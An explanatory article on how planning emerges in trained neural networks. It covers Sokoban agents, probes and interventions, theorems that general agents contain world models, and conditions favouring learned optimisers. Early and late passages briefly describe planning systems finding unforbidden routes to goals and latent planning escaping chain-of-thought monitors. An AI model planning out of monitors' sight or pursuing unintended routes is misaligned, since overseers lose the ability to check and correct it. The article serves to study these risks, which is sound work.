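# How planning emerges in trained AI systems, and how it fails

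## What counts as planning in a trained network

An AI system plans when, at the time of acting, it forms possible courses of action, predicts their consequences and compares them to choose what to do. A chess program plans when it tries out thousands of continuations before it moves. For most of the field's history, programmers wrote this procedure by hand, supplying the rules of the game, a method of searching through moves and a way of scoring the positions reached. In 1943, before such programs existed, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that living things do something similar, carrying working models of the world and trying out actions in them first, as Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) recounts.

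Some neural networks now behave as if they plan, although nobody programmed them to. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs score well. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, so researchers have to run experiments to find out whether a given network plans. Alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems pursue what their designers intend, care about this because a system that plans can find routes to its goal that nobody rewarded in training or thought to forbid. If the planning leaves no trace in the system's text, people who monitor that text for signs of scheming may miss it, a risk that Hanna and Ameisen (2026) raise in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*.

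### Policies, rewards and models

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system, called the agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number the designers chose to measure progress at the task. The agent's policy is the rule that maps a situation to an action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy more exactly, as a mapping from everything the agent has observed and done so far to a probability for each available action. In current systems the policy is usually a trained network.

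The environment's rules can be written as transition probabilities, $p(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. In a board puzzle, each probability is 0 or 1. A robot that rolls forward on a wet floor might reach the next tile nine times in ten and skid the tenth time. An internal model, often called a "world model" in the literature, is whatever in a system predicts how the environment will respond to actions.

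In model-based reinforcement learning, the designers build a separate component that predicts these transitions, and the agent can consult it. Model-free training includes no such component. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes standard model-free agents as acting by a direct pass through a trained network, with no explicit search through hypothetical futures. But "model-free" describes only what the designers build, and the network may still learn to predict transitions and plan with them during training.

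Agents usually have to work for rewards that come later. The standard way to add those up is the discounted return,

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their agent with a discount factor of 0.97, at which a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 5% of an immediate one. A value estimate is a system's estimate of how good a situation or plan will prove to be, typically the return it can expect from there. The planning horizon is the number of steps ahead to which a system projects and judges a plan.

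### A box in a corridor

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which an agent moves boxes onto targets. The agent pushes a box by walking into it and can never pull one. Here is a small level with one box (B), one target (T), the agent (A) and walls (#):

```
######
#...T#
#AB..#
#..###
######
```

The corridor is two squares wide, with a little extra room below its left end. One step is a push plus any walking the agent must do to get behind the box. The only reward is 1, which the agent receives when the box reaches the target.

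A natural habit is to push the box toward the target. The agent already stands behind the box and the target is off to the right, so it pushes right twice. The box is now at the end of the lower row, directly below the target. The agent can't push it up, because it would have to stand below the box, where there is a wall. It can't push the box back to the left either, because there is also a wall on the box's right, so the level can no longer be solved.

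Now suppose an agent projects two plans before moving, "right, right, up" and "up, right, right". After two steps, both plans leave the box one square from the target. On the third step, the push in "up, right, right" is impossible, so that plan's return is 0, while "right, right, up" puts the box on the target for a return of $0.97^2 \approx 0.94$. The agent therefore walks round beneath the box and pushes it up, which looks like a detour. To choose this plan, its internal model only needs to capture that boxes move when pushed and that nothing moves into a wall. The agent doesn't need to have encountered this corridor before.

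Something close to this happens in a real network. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, Bush's plain-language account of the Sokoban work, describes a level where the direct route runs along a corridor. The box would block the agent from getting underneath, and the agent's decoded plan switches to another route.

Solving a puzzle like the corridor doesn't show that a network plans, because learned habits could solve it too. After enough similar levels, training might produce the rule "if there is a wall beneath the lower row, push up first". Or training might produce a value estimate of zero for boxes in corners, and then a two-step projection would be enough to solve the level.

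### The three-part test

To say what would make the difference, Bush and colleagues treat a plan as a sequence of potential future actions and count an agent as planning if it

1. forms plans,
2. evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and
3. is influenced by them when it acts.

The projecting agent in the corridor meets all three conditions, while the agent with the memorised rule may meet none, even though it makes the same moves. A network that meets them by searching among plans is also one kind of learned optimiser, a trained network that searches for outputs that score well on an internal objective.

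The definition depends heavily on its evaluation clause. Bush and colleagues look for signs of evaluation, such as a network dropping or repairing a bad plan, and leave open how the network makes its predictions. Earlier work in reinforcement learning used a stricter definition, under which an agent planned only if it consulted an explicit model of its environment. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, easily meets this stricter definition because it learns a model and then searches that model with a procedure its designers wrote. The stricter definition has the advantage that one can point to the model and the search, but it rules out every model-free agent, whatever the agent's network is doing.

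The relaxed version does stretch the meaning of "predict" considerably. Bush concedes that the Sokoban network does not approximate the full dynamics of its environment, but argues that its internal state can still serve as a model because it can represent possible future actions and predict their effects on the boxes. That seems the right standard for trained networks. In the corridor, the agent needed only two facts about boxes and walls, and it would be odd to deny that it planned because it lacked the rest of the dynamics.

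Definitions at the other end count any representation of the future as planning. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model plans at the scale of a paragraph if information about the paragraph can be decoded from the model's activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output) before the model writes it. This makes planning easy to test for. In a fairly small model, they recovered roughly as much information about the next paragraph as its first five tokens (word-pieces) would reveal. They caution that a powerful decoder may infer a plan that is not there, and that a failure to decode a plan does not show that there is none.

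Hanna and Ameisen raise a more basic objection: if decodable future outputs were enough to count as planning, networks that don't plan would qualify. A network that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on has a perfectly decodable future, since the number five places ahead is always the current one plus ten. But the network only has to add two each time, without comparing options or working toward a goal.

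### Does planning have to improve with time?

Researchers also disagree about what running a simulation must achieve. A chess player may see an obvious move at once, then find a better one by imagining continuations, without learning anything from new games. Some researchers consider this kind of improvement characteristic of planners. Their example is AlphaGo, the Go program that combined trained networks with a search through possible games. Its moves improve when the search has more time. Without the search, the network gives the same answer to the same board no matter how much time it has, so on this view it is not planning.

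Others count a network as planning if it does something like simulation and its output depends on that simulation in the right way. A single pass through the network could in principle meet this definition.

The strict and looser views differ over what should happen when a system simulates and answers a problem, then gets the same problem again. The strict view counts the first round of simulating as planning only if it could make the second answer better, while the looser view doesn't require this. Planning in the strict sense is worth worrying about because a system that improves its own policy by thinking can change its behaviour without any new data. The looser view is enough for the narrower question of whether predicted consequences steer an action, and the three-part test is a version of that view.

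A practical difficulty for the looser view is that a network with eight layers can carry out only a few operations in sequence, which leaves little room for simulation. Researchers still disagree about how serious this is, since search often delivers much of its benefit after examining a few positions, and designers can run the same layers repeatedly. Either way, a gain from extra thinking time is better treated as evidence of planning than as part of its definition.

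### Three grades of evidence

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes behavioural, representational and mechanistic evidence about what goes on in a language model. The same grades apply to planning in any network. In practice, behavioural evidence comes from watching what the system does, representational evidence from reading its activations with probes, and mechanistic evidence from changing those activations.

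In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) chose to judge planning by behaviour alone. They argued that an agent that can plan should cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from modest amounts of data and do better when given time to think before its first move. Their model-free Sokoban agent did all three. However, some other mechanism, such as an elaborate set of learned rules, might produce the same behaviour. The benefit from thinking time is probably the hardest to explain without planning, because a simple lookup would not improve with extra time, but rules that a network applies repeatedly could.

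Bad behaviour is ambiguous too, because an observer who sees only a network's moves might wrongly conclude that it has no information about better ones. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied three language models navigating a small grid. At 34% to 58% of the positions tested, depending on the model, it chose a worse move even though information about which move was better could be decoded from its activations.

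That result came from a probe, a small classifier trained to read specific information from a network's activations. Probes can show that the activations contain information about future actions, which behaviour cannot show. A standard concern is that the probe may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. To test this, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw puzzle board. It did far worse, so the network must have done most of the computation. A deeper concern is that the network may never use the information the probe reads.

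Geiger and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a tiny network that makes the point exactly. It takes three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$ and computes three intermediate values:

$$h_1 = i + j, \qquad h_2 = i + j + k, \qquad h_3 = k.$$

The output is $h_2$, so $h_1$ and $h_3$ could be set to anything without changing it. A probe on $h_1$ still recovers $i + j$ without error, and a probe on $h_3$ recovers $k$. The network does not use these values to compute its answer by adding $i$ and $j$ and then adding $k$. Large networks can also carry unused values like these, a limitation of probing that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which other methods must then confirm.

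Researchers usually confirm that activations hold a plan by changing them and checking whether behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts. If a set of activations holds the plan "push up first", overwriting it with "push right first" should make the agent push right first, and a random change of the same size should not. Recent definitions of planning in language models require this kind of causal evidence. For instance, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani et al., 2025) requires that suppressing a representation of a later word also changes the word the model writes next, and Hanna and Ameisen set two other causal conditions.

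Interventions also have limits, since they can show that some activations matter without showing what information those activations carry. This is a reason to use a probe as well. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image-processing networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing certain activations changed the network's answer even though probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count easily, but replacing the activations didn't change the answer.

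Probing and overwriting together still leave part of the three-part test unsettled. Suppose a network has memorised "push up first" for this type of corridor and stores the instruction in its activations until it acts. A probe will find the instruction, and overwriting it will redirect the agent, even though the network hasn't evaluated anything. To rule this out, researchers need to watch the plan being made. They can look for routes that the network takes up and then abandons when they lead to a dead end, for plans that get more accurate with extra computation, and for sensible plans in levels unlike those in training. This is the hardest part of the case to make, and much of the evidence for it comes from looking at examples and judging what they resemble.

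### Planning on the page and planning in activations

Language models can also plan in the text they write. Asked to solve the corridor, a model may write that pushing right would trap the box, consider going up instead, and then give its first move. Researchers call these written intermediate steps a chain of thought. Latent planning happens in a model's activations and does not appear in its text. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) gives rhyming couplets as the standard case. The end of a line has to rhyme with a word from much earlier, and the model may or may not have chosen the rhyming word before it starts the line.

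Written plans are much easier to study than latent ones. Anyone can read the candidate routes and predicted consequences, which appear to satisfy the first two parts of the test. The third part still needs an experiment, because a model could write a sound plan and then choose its move on other grounds. Researchers can intervene causally by editing the written plan and checking whether the move follows the edit. Latent plans can't be read, so researchers have to rely on behaviour, probes and changes to the activations. A model might also combine the two kinds, listing several routes in its text and choosing between them in its activations, so that a reader sees the options but not how the model chose.

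## When success at many goals requires an internal model

Probes and interventions test one network at a time, but a theorem can cover agents of any architecture or training. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works. Anyone with access to the agent's policy can use it to calculate, approximately, how the environment responds to every action. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently by sensing and reacting, without learning explicit representations of the world. The theorem limits the range of goals an agent can achieve this way.

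### The setting

The theorem covers simple environments with finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent always observes the exact state. It must also be possible to get from every state to every other, because the proof uses goals that require the agent to return to the same state repeatedly. The Sokoban corridor fails this last condition because a box at the end of the lower row can never come back.

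The agent receives a goal along with its observations, so one policy can pursue many goals. The simplest goals are to reach a state or take an action now, on the next step or eventually. A longer goal consists of several simple goals in a fixed order, and its depth, $n$, is the number of simple goals it contains. Goals can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either carry out a series of repairs on a broken machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

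The theorem measures competence by a failure rate, $\delta$. On every goal of depth $n$ or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible policy. If the best policy would get the machine repaired or reported 80% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must do so at least 72% of the time. The only other assumption about the agent is that it acts without randomness.

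Under these conditions, the policy determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

### Reading a probability from a choice

Take the robot on the wet floor, which reaches the next tile nine times in ten when it rolls forward. An observer who doesn't know this number can work it out by giving the robot a series of goals and noting only its first action each time. Each goal has two alternatives:

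- beep, then roll forward from this tile ten times and reach the next tile at most $k$ times
- flash a light, then roll forward from this tile ten times and reach the next tile more than $k$ times

The robot must return to the starting tile between attempts and can't influence how often it skids. It can only pick the likelier alternative, and its first action reveals which one it picked.

The observer starts at $k = 0$ and works upward. Reaching the next tile more than 0 times is almost certain, so the robot flashes its light. At $k = 8$, "at most 8" has a probability of only 0.26, so it flashes again. At $k = 9$, "at most 9" has a probability of 0.65, so it beeps. The robot switched at $k = 9$ with 10 attempts, so the estimate is 0.9. In general, the number of successes in $N$ attempts follows a binomial distribution, an optimal agent switches at its median, and the median is always within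 one of $NP$. More attempts therefore give a finer estimate. They also make the goal deeper, because $N$ attempts require a depth of $2N+1$, with one subgoal for the first action and two for each attempt.

An imperfect agent may pick the less likely alternative if it is nearly as good. With $\delta = 0.1$, the robot must pick the more likely one here, because 0.26 is too far below 0.74 and 0.35 is too far below 0.65. With $\delta = 0.7$, it could switch anywhere from 8 to 10, and the estimate could be 0.8, 0.9 or 1.

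Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome recovers all the transition probabilities. Unlike a probe, the procedure needs no training and no access to the agent's activations. It requires the agent to be competent only at these either-or goals, not at every goal of depth $n$.

### How accurate the model has to be

The table works out the bound for a few cases.

| True probability $P$ | Failure rate $\delta$ | Goal depth $n$ | Attempts | Error at most |
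|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 25 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 201 | 100 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 451 | 225 | 0.105 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 51 | 25 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 881 | 440 | 0.005 |

Quadrupling the depth roughly halves the error. Depth can also compensate for poor performance. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must still have a fairly accurate model if it sustains that fraction at depth 451.

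For rare transitions, the permitted error can exceed the probability being estimated. At depth 51, it is about twice the probability when $P = 0.01$. In 25 attempts, an outcome with a 1% chance has a 78% chance of never occurring. An optimal agent therefore picks "at most $k$" for every $k$, as it would if the outcome were impossible. Its choices first differ at 69 attempts, when at least one occurrence becomes more likely than none. So an agent can be highly competent at goals of moderate depth without having learned that a certain move has a 1% chance of sending it down the stairs.

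The guarantee does not hold at a depth of one, where agents pursue only the immediate outcome of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved in a separate theorem that even an optimal agent of this kind need not learn a model. Its choices would also be optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effects, whatever the probabilities of those effects, so the choices put no limit on the transition probabilities. The agent must still learn which action is best for each immediate goal, but that ranking can't be used to predict what happens over several steps.

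### Recovering a model from agents that sometimes fail

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, ten agents for each amount, and then recovered the transition probabilities using a simplified version of the procedure. With goals of depth 10, the average error fell from 0.171 for the least trained agents to 0.066 for the most trained. With goals of depth 100, it fell from 0.156 to 0.032, and increasing the depth to 600 barely reduced it further. The remaining error probably comes from the agents, because 10,000 steps give about a hundred tries of each action in each state, and a frequency estimated from a hundred tries is typically off by a few hundredths.

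The experiment tests the recovery procedure more than it tests the idea that model-free agents contain models. Although the procedure had access only to the policy, each agent had an explicit model, which it learned from the random steps and used to choose its actions.

Every agent also failed some goals completely, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The recovery worked anyway, because average performance was good. We should expect complete failures from any agent whose model is slightly wrong. Suppose the true probability of success is 0.5 and the agent's model has 0.55. Over a thousand attempts, the agent will bet on a success rate above 52.5%, and it will win that bet only about 5% of the time. With more attempts, its chances of winning approach zero.

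Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, proved a general version of this. If a deterministic agent without memory is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal on which it does worse. The original theorem still holds at any fixed depth. Richens and colleagues also conclude that an agent with any failure rate below 1 must have an arbitrarily accurate model if the goals are deep enough, but a suboptimal agent that is deterministic and has no memory cannot stay within a fixed failure rate below 1 on all goals as depth grows.

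Lu and colleagues therefore test competence one transition at a time. In a maze with 625 cells, they placed a key and a door at transitions where the agent passed their test, and it fetched the key and opened the door by near-optimal routes. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions where it failed, it often got stuck in loops. The test requires the transition's true probability, or a good estimate of it, so it can only confirm that an agent has learned something the tester already knows. They also proved that when an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a different environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent, so an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether the agent has a wrong model or plans badly with a right one.

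### Random policies, hidden states and fewer goals

Many trained policies choose actions at random from a learned distribution, which the original theorem doesn't allow. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to these policies, provided the failure rate is below one half. This condition is needed because an agent that flips a coin between the two alternatives always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices carry no information about the environment. The guarantee is also looser than the original. For $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and 25 attempts, the permitted error rises from 0.105 to about 0.19.

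Cifuentes also removed the assumption that the agent observes the true state. Even if every state looks the same to the agent, its choices still reveal the transition probabilities, because the goals refer to the true states. An agent that wanders at random will eventually make the required attempts, even if it can't tell that it has made them or achieved the goal, so it only has to get its first choice right. If the goals refer to observations instead, an agent in this environment can be optimal without having learned any of the probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if goals rewarded speed, since wandering at random would no longer be good enough.

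*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) examines what agents must learn about things they can't see, which is the useful question for most real agents. It defines success by what the agent can observe. Different hidden dynamics can produce the same observations, so success doesn't reveal the hidden probabilities, but it does require a memory that separates histories that call for different predictions. The paper also extends the theorem for fully observed environments to agents that are good only on average, like those in the experiment. For these agents, the permitted error includes a part that is at least as large as the average failure rate and doesn't shrink with depth.

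Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, reached a similar conclusion about agents that work in several environments and are never told which one they are in. Imagine two buildings with identical junctions, where the exit is to the left in one and to the right in the other. An agent that does well in both must reach the junction with different memories in each. Suppose a wrong turn lowers the agent's score by 0.5, the agent always reaches the junction, and its score is at most 0.05 below the best possible in either building (ignoring discounting). The distributions of its memory states in the two buildings must then differ by at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. This result is stronger than a claim about the agent's policy because it concerns the agent's internal state. But the agent could satisfy it by remembering only which building it is in, which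 is far from a model of either building. To derive the transition probabilities from the memory, Yamin and colleagues also had to assume that it contains enough information to predict the values of a set of goals that test the next step.

Cifuentes also simplified the goals. Written out in full, "at most 12 successes in 25 attempts" covers every order in which the successes could occur, about 16.8 million sequences. Cifuentes showed that goals with only two sequences are enough, such as "ten successes in a row or twenty failures in a row." By varying the two lengths, an observer can find where the agent's choice switches and solve for the probability. For deterministic agents, the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, faster than the original $1/\sqrt{n}$.

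### What ordinary goals require

Even the simpler goals are peculiar, since hardly anyone wants a robot to either succeed ten times in a row or fail twenty times in a row. These goals make the agent bet on a transition probability, so it's not surprising that an agent that bets well must have learned that probability. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) object that this class of goals feels unnatural, and ask what an agent has to learn to maximise a single ordinary reward.

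An older answer is Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem from 1970, often summarized as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem proves much less. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that an agent which keeps its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. The policy counts as a model because it assigns an action to each state. A policy that takes the same action in every state would also qualify, so a valve that is always open would be a model of its boiler, although nobody could use it to predict what the boiler will do.

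Harwood and colleagues replace the slogan with a quantity. They consider an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions, and an observer who starts out knowing nothing about its transition probabilities. If the observer learns which deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal for some reward, the observer gains exactly

$$n \log_2 m \text{ bits}$$

of information about the environment. This holds for any reward that depends on the state and isn't the same everywhere, and for all the usual ways of adding up rewards over time.

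The proof works by counting. There are $m^n$ possible policies, and in almost every environment exactly one of them is optimal. Swapping the labels of the actions changes which policy is optimal, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible environments by a factor of $m^n$, which provides $n \log_2 m$ bits of information.

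For an environment the size of the experiment's, with 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. The environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the optimal policy carries about a fortieth of a bit for each, which is much too little to predict with. The 46 bits are also exactly the amount needed to write the policy down as 20 choices among five actions. Even a constant policy carries the full 46 bits if the observer knows that it is optimal, because the information depends on that knowledge. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form the information takes inside the agent.

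An AI system thus needs very little of an internal model to succeed at one ordinary goal, but much more to succeed at a great many varied goals. The either-or goals are an extreme case that requires a nearly complete model. Nobody has yet worked out where the goals people give to AI systems fall between a single ordinary goal and this extreme.

### From an encoded model to planning

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. For example, an agent could act from a lookup table. The experimental environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. With 25 attempts, the proof needs 25 goals for each combination, so the table could cover them all with 50,000 stored first actions and a fixed rule for getting back to each state. An observer could recover the transition probabilities from this table, but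 the agent would fail the three-part test for planning because it forms and compares nothing when it acts. The computation happened earlier, when the table was filled in.

The table is feasible only because the proof needs so few goals. The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no table could hold an answer to every goal of depth 51. An agent competent at all of them would have to work out many of its answers when given a goal, and planning with a model is an obvious way to do that. This is a good reason to expect very general agents to plan, though it doesn't prove that they do, and the reason is weaker for an agent that handles a limited range of goals.

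If model-free training produces a sufficiently general agent, the theorem implies that the agent has learned a model of its environment on its own. *General agents need world models*, a conference poster on the same work by Richens, Abel and colleagues, sums up one consequence as "No model-free path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The theorem rules out a sufficiently general agent that has learned nothing about how its environment responds, but it does not rule out model-free training as a way to produce one that has.

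The agent-like structure problem is the open question of whether a capable agent must also keep its model and its search in separate parts. The conjecture is that a system which robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of outcomes very probably contains a model it can consult and a search process that takes in a problem and returns a plan. The word "robustly" excludes cases like a script that waits a day and then takes over thousands of computers through a security hole. The script has a large effect without any model, but only until someone patches the hole. None of the theorems about behaviour can settle the conjecture, because two systems can behave identically but be built differently.

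A planner can work without keeping a lasting model. It starts with a rough plan, draws a few candidate models that fit its data, adjusts the plan to do slightly better in them, then discards the models and repeats. Given enough time, it should arrive at the same plan as an agent that first learns a model and then searches it, but its memory never contains a model that sums up everything it has learned. This design generally takes more computation than learning a model and planning separately, so pressure for efficiency might favour separate parts in trained networks, though nobody has shown that the most efficient design must have them.

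## Which tasks and training objectives favour planning

Training turns a network into a planner only if planning scores better than habits that need less computation, and if a series of small changes to the weights can produce it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) described conditions under which they expected training to produce a learned optimiser. They argued from theory because they expected learned optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Later experiments provide evidence about several of these conditions.

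### When search repays its cost

Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so a network gains nothing by searching. Chess and Go have so many possible lines of play that most positions are new, and the best programs search at each move. Hubinger and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a rule learned in training has to work in every situation the network might meet, while a search at the time of acting only has to find a good action for the current situation.

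They put this into a toy model. Suppose an environment has $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has $P$ bits of optimisation to spend, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Building a network that does $x$ bits of search for itself costs $f(x)$ of them, and training spreads the rest over the $N$ situations. Each situation then receives

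$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

The table shows how this behaves for $P = 10{,}000$ and an invented cost of $f(x) = x^2$.

| Situations $N$ | Best amount of search $x$ | Total per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10,000.25 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

The network should do almost no searching of its own when there is only one situation, but when there are a thousand, the best use of the whole training budget is to build the ability to search.

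The result depends on $f$ staying the same as $N$ grows. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a search procedure looks much the same in any environment, though they concede that $f$ will vary somewhat. Other alignment researchers objected that a useful search has to contain knowledge of its environment, such as which options are worth trying. If $f$ rose in proportion to $N$, so that $f(x) = N g(x)$, the total would be $P/N - g(x) + x$, and greater diversity would no longer make more search worthwhile. Diversity should therefore favour planning most when the situations differ but share rules that a planner can reuse. Sokoban is a good example because its levels differ but boxes and walls always work the same way.

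Diversity may not even be necessary if training favours short descriptions. Listing every turn in a single long maze takes a lot of information, whereas a general method for solving mazes is fairly short. A strong enough preference for short descriptions could therefore produce a network that solves all mazes after training on one. Real training has some bias toward simplicity. Designers may penalise large weights or reuse the same weights in several places, and neural networks tend to fit simple functions even without such measures.

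The network also needs enough capacity to hold a search procedure. A lookup table that learns the output for each input separately can never become a planner, however large it is. But spare capacity reduces the need to compress, since a very large network could store a huge number of habits instead of learning to search.

A limit on computation time discourages planning. Search takes time whenever the network acts, so a penalty on slow answers should favour habits learned during training. Memory makes the limit less restrictive, because a recurrent network carries activations from one step to the next and can continue the same computation across several steps.

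Finally, training has to be able to produce planning. Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a network in small steps, so it may never build a full search procedure if a partial one works no better than none.

These conditions also suggest how to avoid planners. Hubinger and colleagues propose that training many systems on narrow tasks, instead of one system on everything, might work.

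### What search needs and what it wastes

Search generalises well only if the network can identify its options, predict what each would lead to and estimate how good the results would be. In the Sokoban corridor, a planner whose internal model allowed boxes to be pulled could compare its plans flawlessly and still trap the box, while an agent with a decent habit would solve the level. A new environment may make the predictions as unreliable as the habits.

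Critics also doubt that hard tasks require search, since a large enough collection of heuristics might play even chess well. Heuristics do fail on some artificial tasks. In one, a player starts with a random string of characters and takes ten turns. On each turn, the player adds A or B to the end, and a function called SHA-256 scrambles the result into a new string. The player wins if the final string, written in binary, starts with 1. The scrambling leaves no useful pattern to learn, so a player who relies on heuristics wins half the time. Checking both options before the last turn raises this to 75%, and checking all four combinations before the last two turns raises it to about 94%. It's much less clear how many realistic tasks resemble this one.

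A more general objection is that gradient descent doesn't select for short programs as such. It adjusts a network that does a fixed amount of computation for each output, and it keeps whatever scores best within that limit. Search programs are short to write down but slow to run, and every candidate plan the network evaluates uses computation that could have gone into a better direct guess. On this view, trained networks should mostly contain large collections of heuristics.

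This seems right about exhaustive search but less convincing about planning in general. People often solve hard problems after considering a few dozen possibilities, because they know from experience which ones to consider. A network could likewise use heuristics to propose two or three plans and compare only those, and in the corridor comparing two was enough.

### Navigation with changing rewards

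In *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2025) varied the task to check whether planning appeared in recurrent networks that navigated a small environment. In the easier tasks, the network had to reach a stationary goal or intercept a moving one. In the hardest, every location had its own reward at every moment, drawn at random between −1 and +1 for each trial, so the best route might skip an immediate reward to reach a larger one later. The network received the whole reward schedule before it moved, and then had to act without seeing it again.

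Networks trained on the hardest task developed an explicit representation of the route ahead. Probes could decode from the networks' activations where the agent would be at each future step, even when it started from locations left out of the probes' training. The networks used a different pattern of activation for each number of steps ahead. The connections between the patterns for consecutive steps closely matched the map of the environment, with a correlation of 0.91, against 0.72 for control environments, so the networks had learned an internal model and stored it in their weights.

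Jensen and colleagues call this design a "spacetime attractor" because the network's activity settles into a stable pattern that represents a whole path through space and time. Representations of places that the agent can reach one after the other reinforce each other, while representations of different places at the same moment suppress each other. Rewards strengthen the representations of the places where they will appear. Many routes therefore compete at once, without the network simulating them one by one.

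To test this account, the researchers altered the network's activations in an environment with two good routes. A strong push toward a single location on the worse route made the network represent that whole route, including steps the researchers had not touched. Weaker changes had little effect, as did pushes of similar size in random directions. Once the push ended, the network returned to the better route. This looks a lot like forming and evaluating plans, although the network evaluates them through competition rather than a search that one could follow step by step.

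Networks trained on the easier tasks did not reliably develop these representations, even when the goal moved. They also failed on the hardest task, while networks trained on the hardest task could do the easier ones. This is probably because training penalised large weights and high activity, and simpler methods could solve the easier tasks with less of both. Networks with too few units to build a spacetime attractor failed on the hardest task, which suggests that gradient descent did not readily find a less demanding method there. Both results fit the idea that planning appears when its benefits outweigh the penalties and the network has enough units to support it.

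Jensen and colleagues' hand-built agents show why timing matters. One learned a fixed value estimate for each location, which worked only while the goal stayed the same from trial to trial. Another combined a map with the current trial's rewards, so it could handle a new goal in each trial. But it averaged rewards over time, so it could not work out when to be at each location and missed moving goals. An agent that represents each future moment separately avoids this problem.

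In a further experiment, the walls differed on every trial and the network received their positions as input. It performed nearly as well as networks trained in a single layout. Its weights stayed the same across layouts, but the wall input changed which connections were effective, so the internal model matched the current layout.

### How next-token training can remove the pressure to plan

A language model mostly learns by predicting the next token in existing text. During this training it always receives the true earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself, a practice known as teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a puzzle in which teacher forcing removes the need to look ahead. Several branches lead out from a start node, and the model has to write the path to a goal at the end of one of them. Here is a small example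 of such a star graph, with start 5 and goal 1:

```
      +--> 7 --> 2 --> 9
 5 ---|
      +--> 4 --> 8 --> 1
```

The model receives the edges in random order (8→1, 5→7, 2→9, 4→8, 5→4, 7→2), followed by the start and the goal. The correct answer is 5, 4, 8, 1. The numbers and the order of the edges change from puzzle to puzzle, so the model can't memorise a route. During training, the three nodes after the start require quite different things:

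- After "5", the model must choose between 7 and 4. It can do this by working back from the goal, since 8 leads to 1 and 4 leads to 8.
- After "5, 4", it must write 8. Only one edge starts at 4, so the model can copy the other end of that edge.
- After "5, 4, 8", it can copy 1 in the same way.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the copying a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. Models learn to copy quickly, and then only the first choice still provides a training signal for working back from the goal. That signal is weak because working back takes several lookups in a row, and one wrong lookup makes the answer no better than a guess. If each of four steps had ten candidate operations, training would have to find one combination among 10,000 with no sign that it was getting closer.

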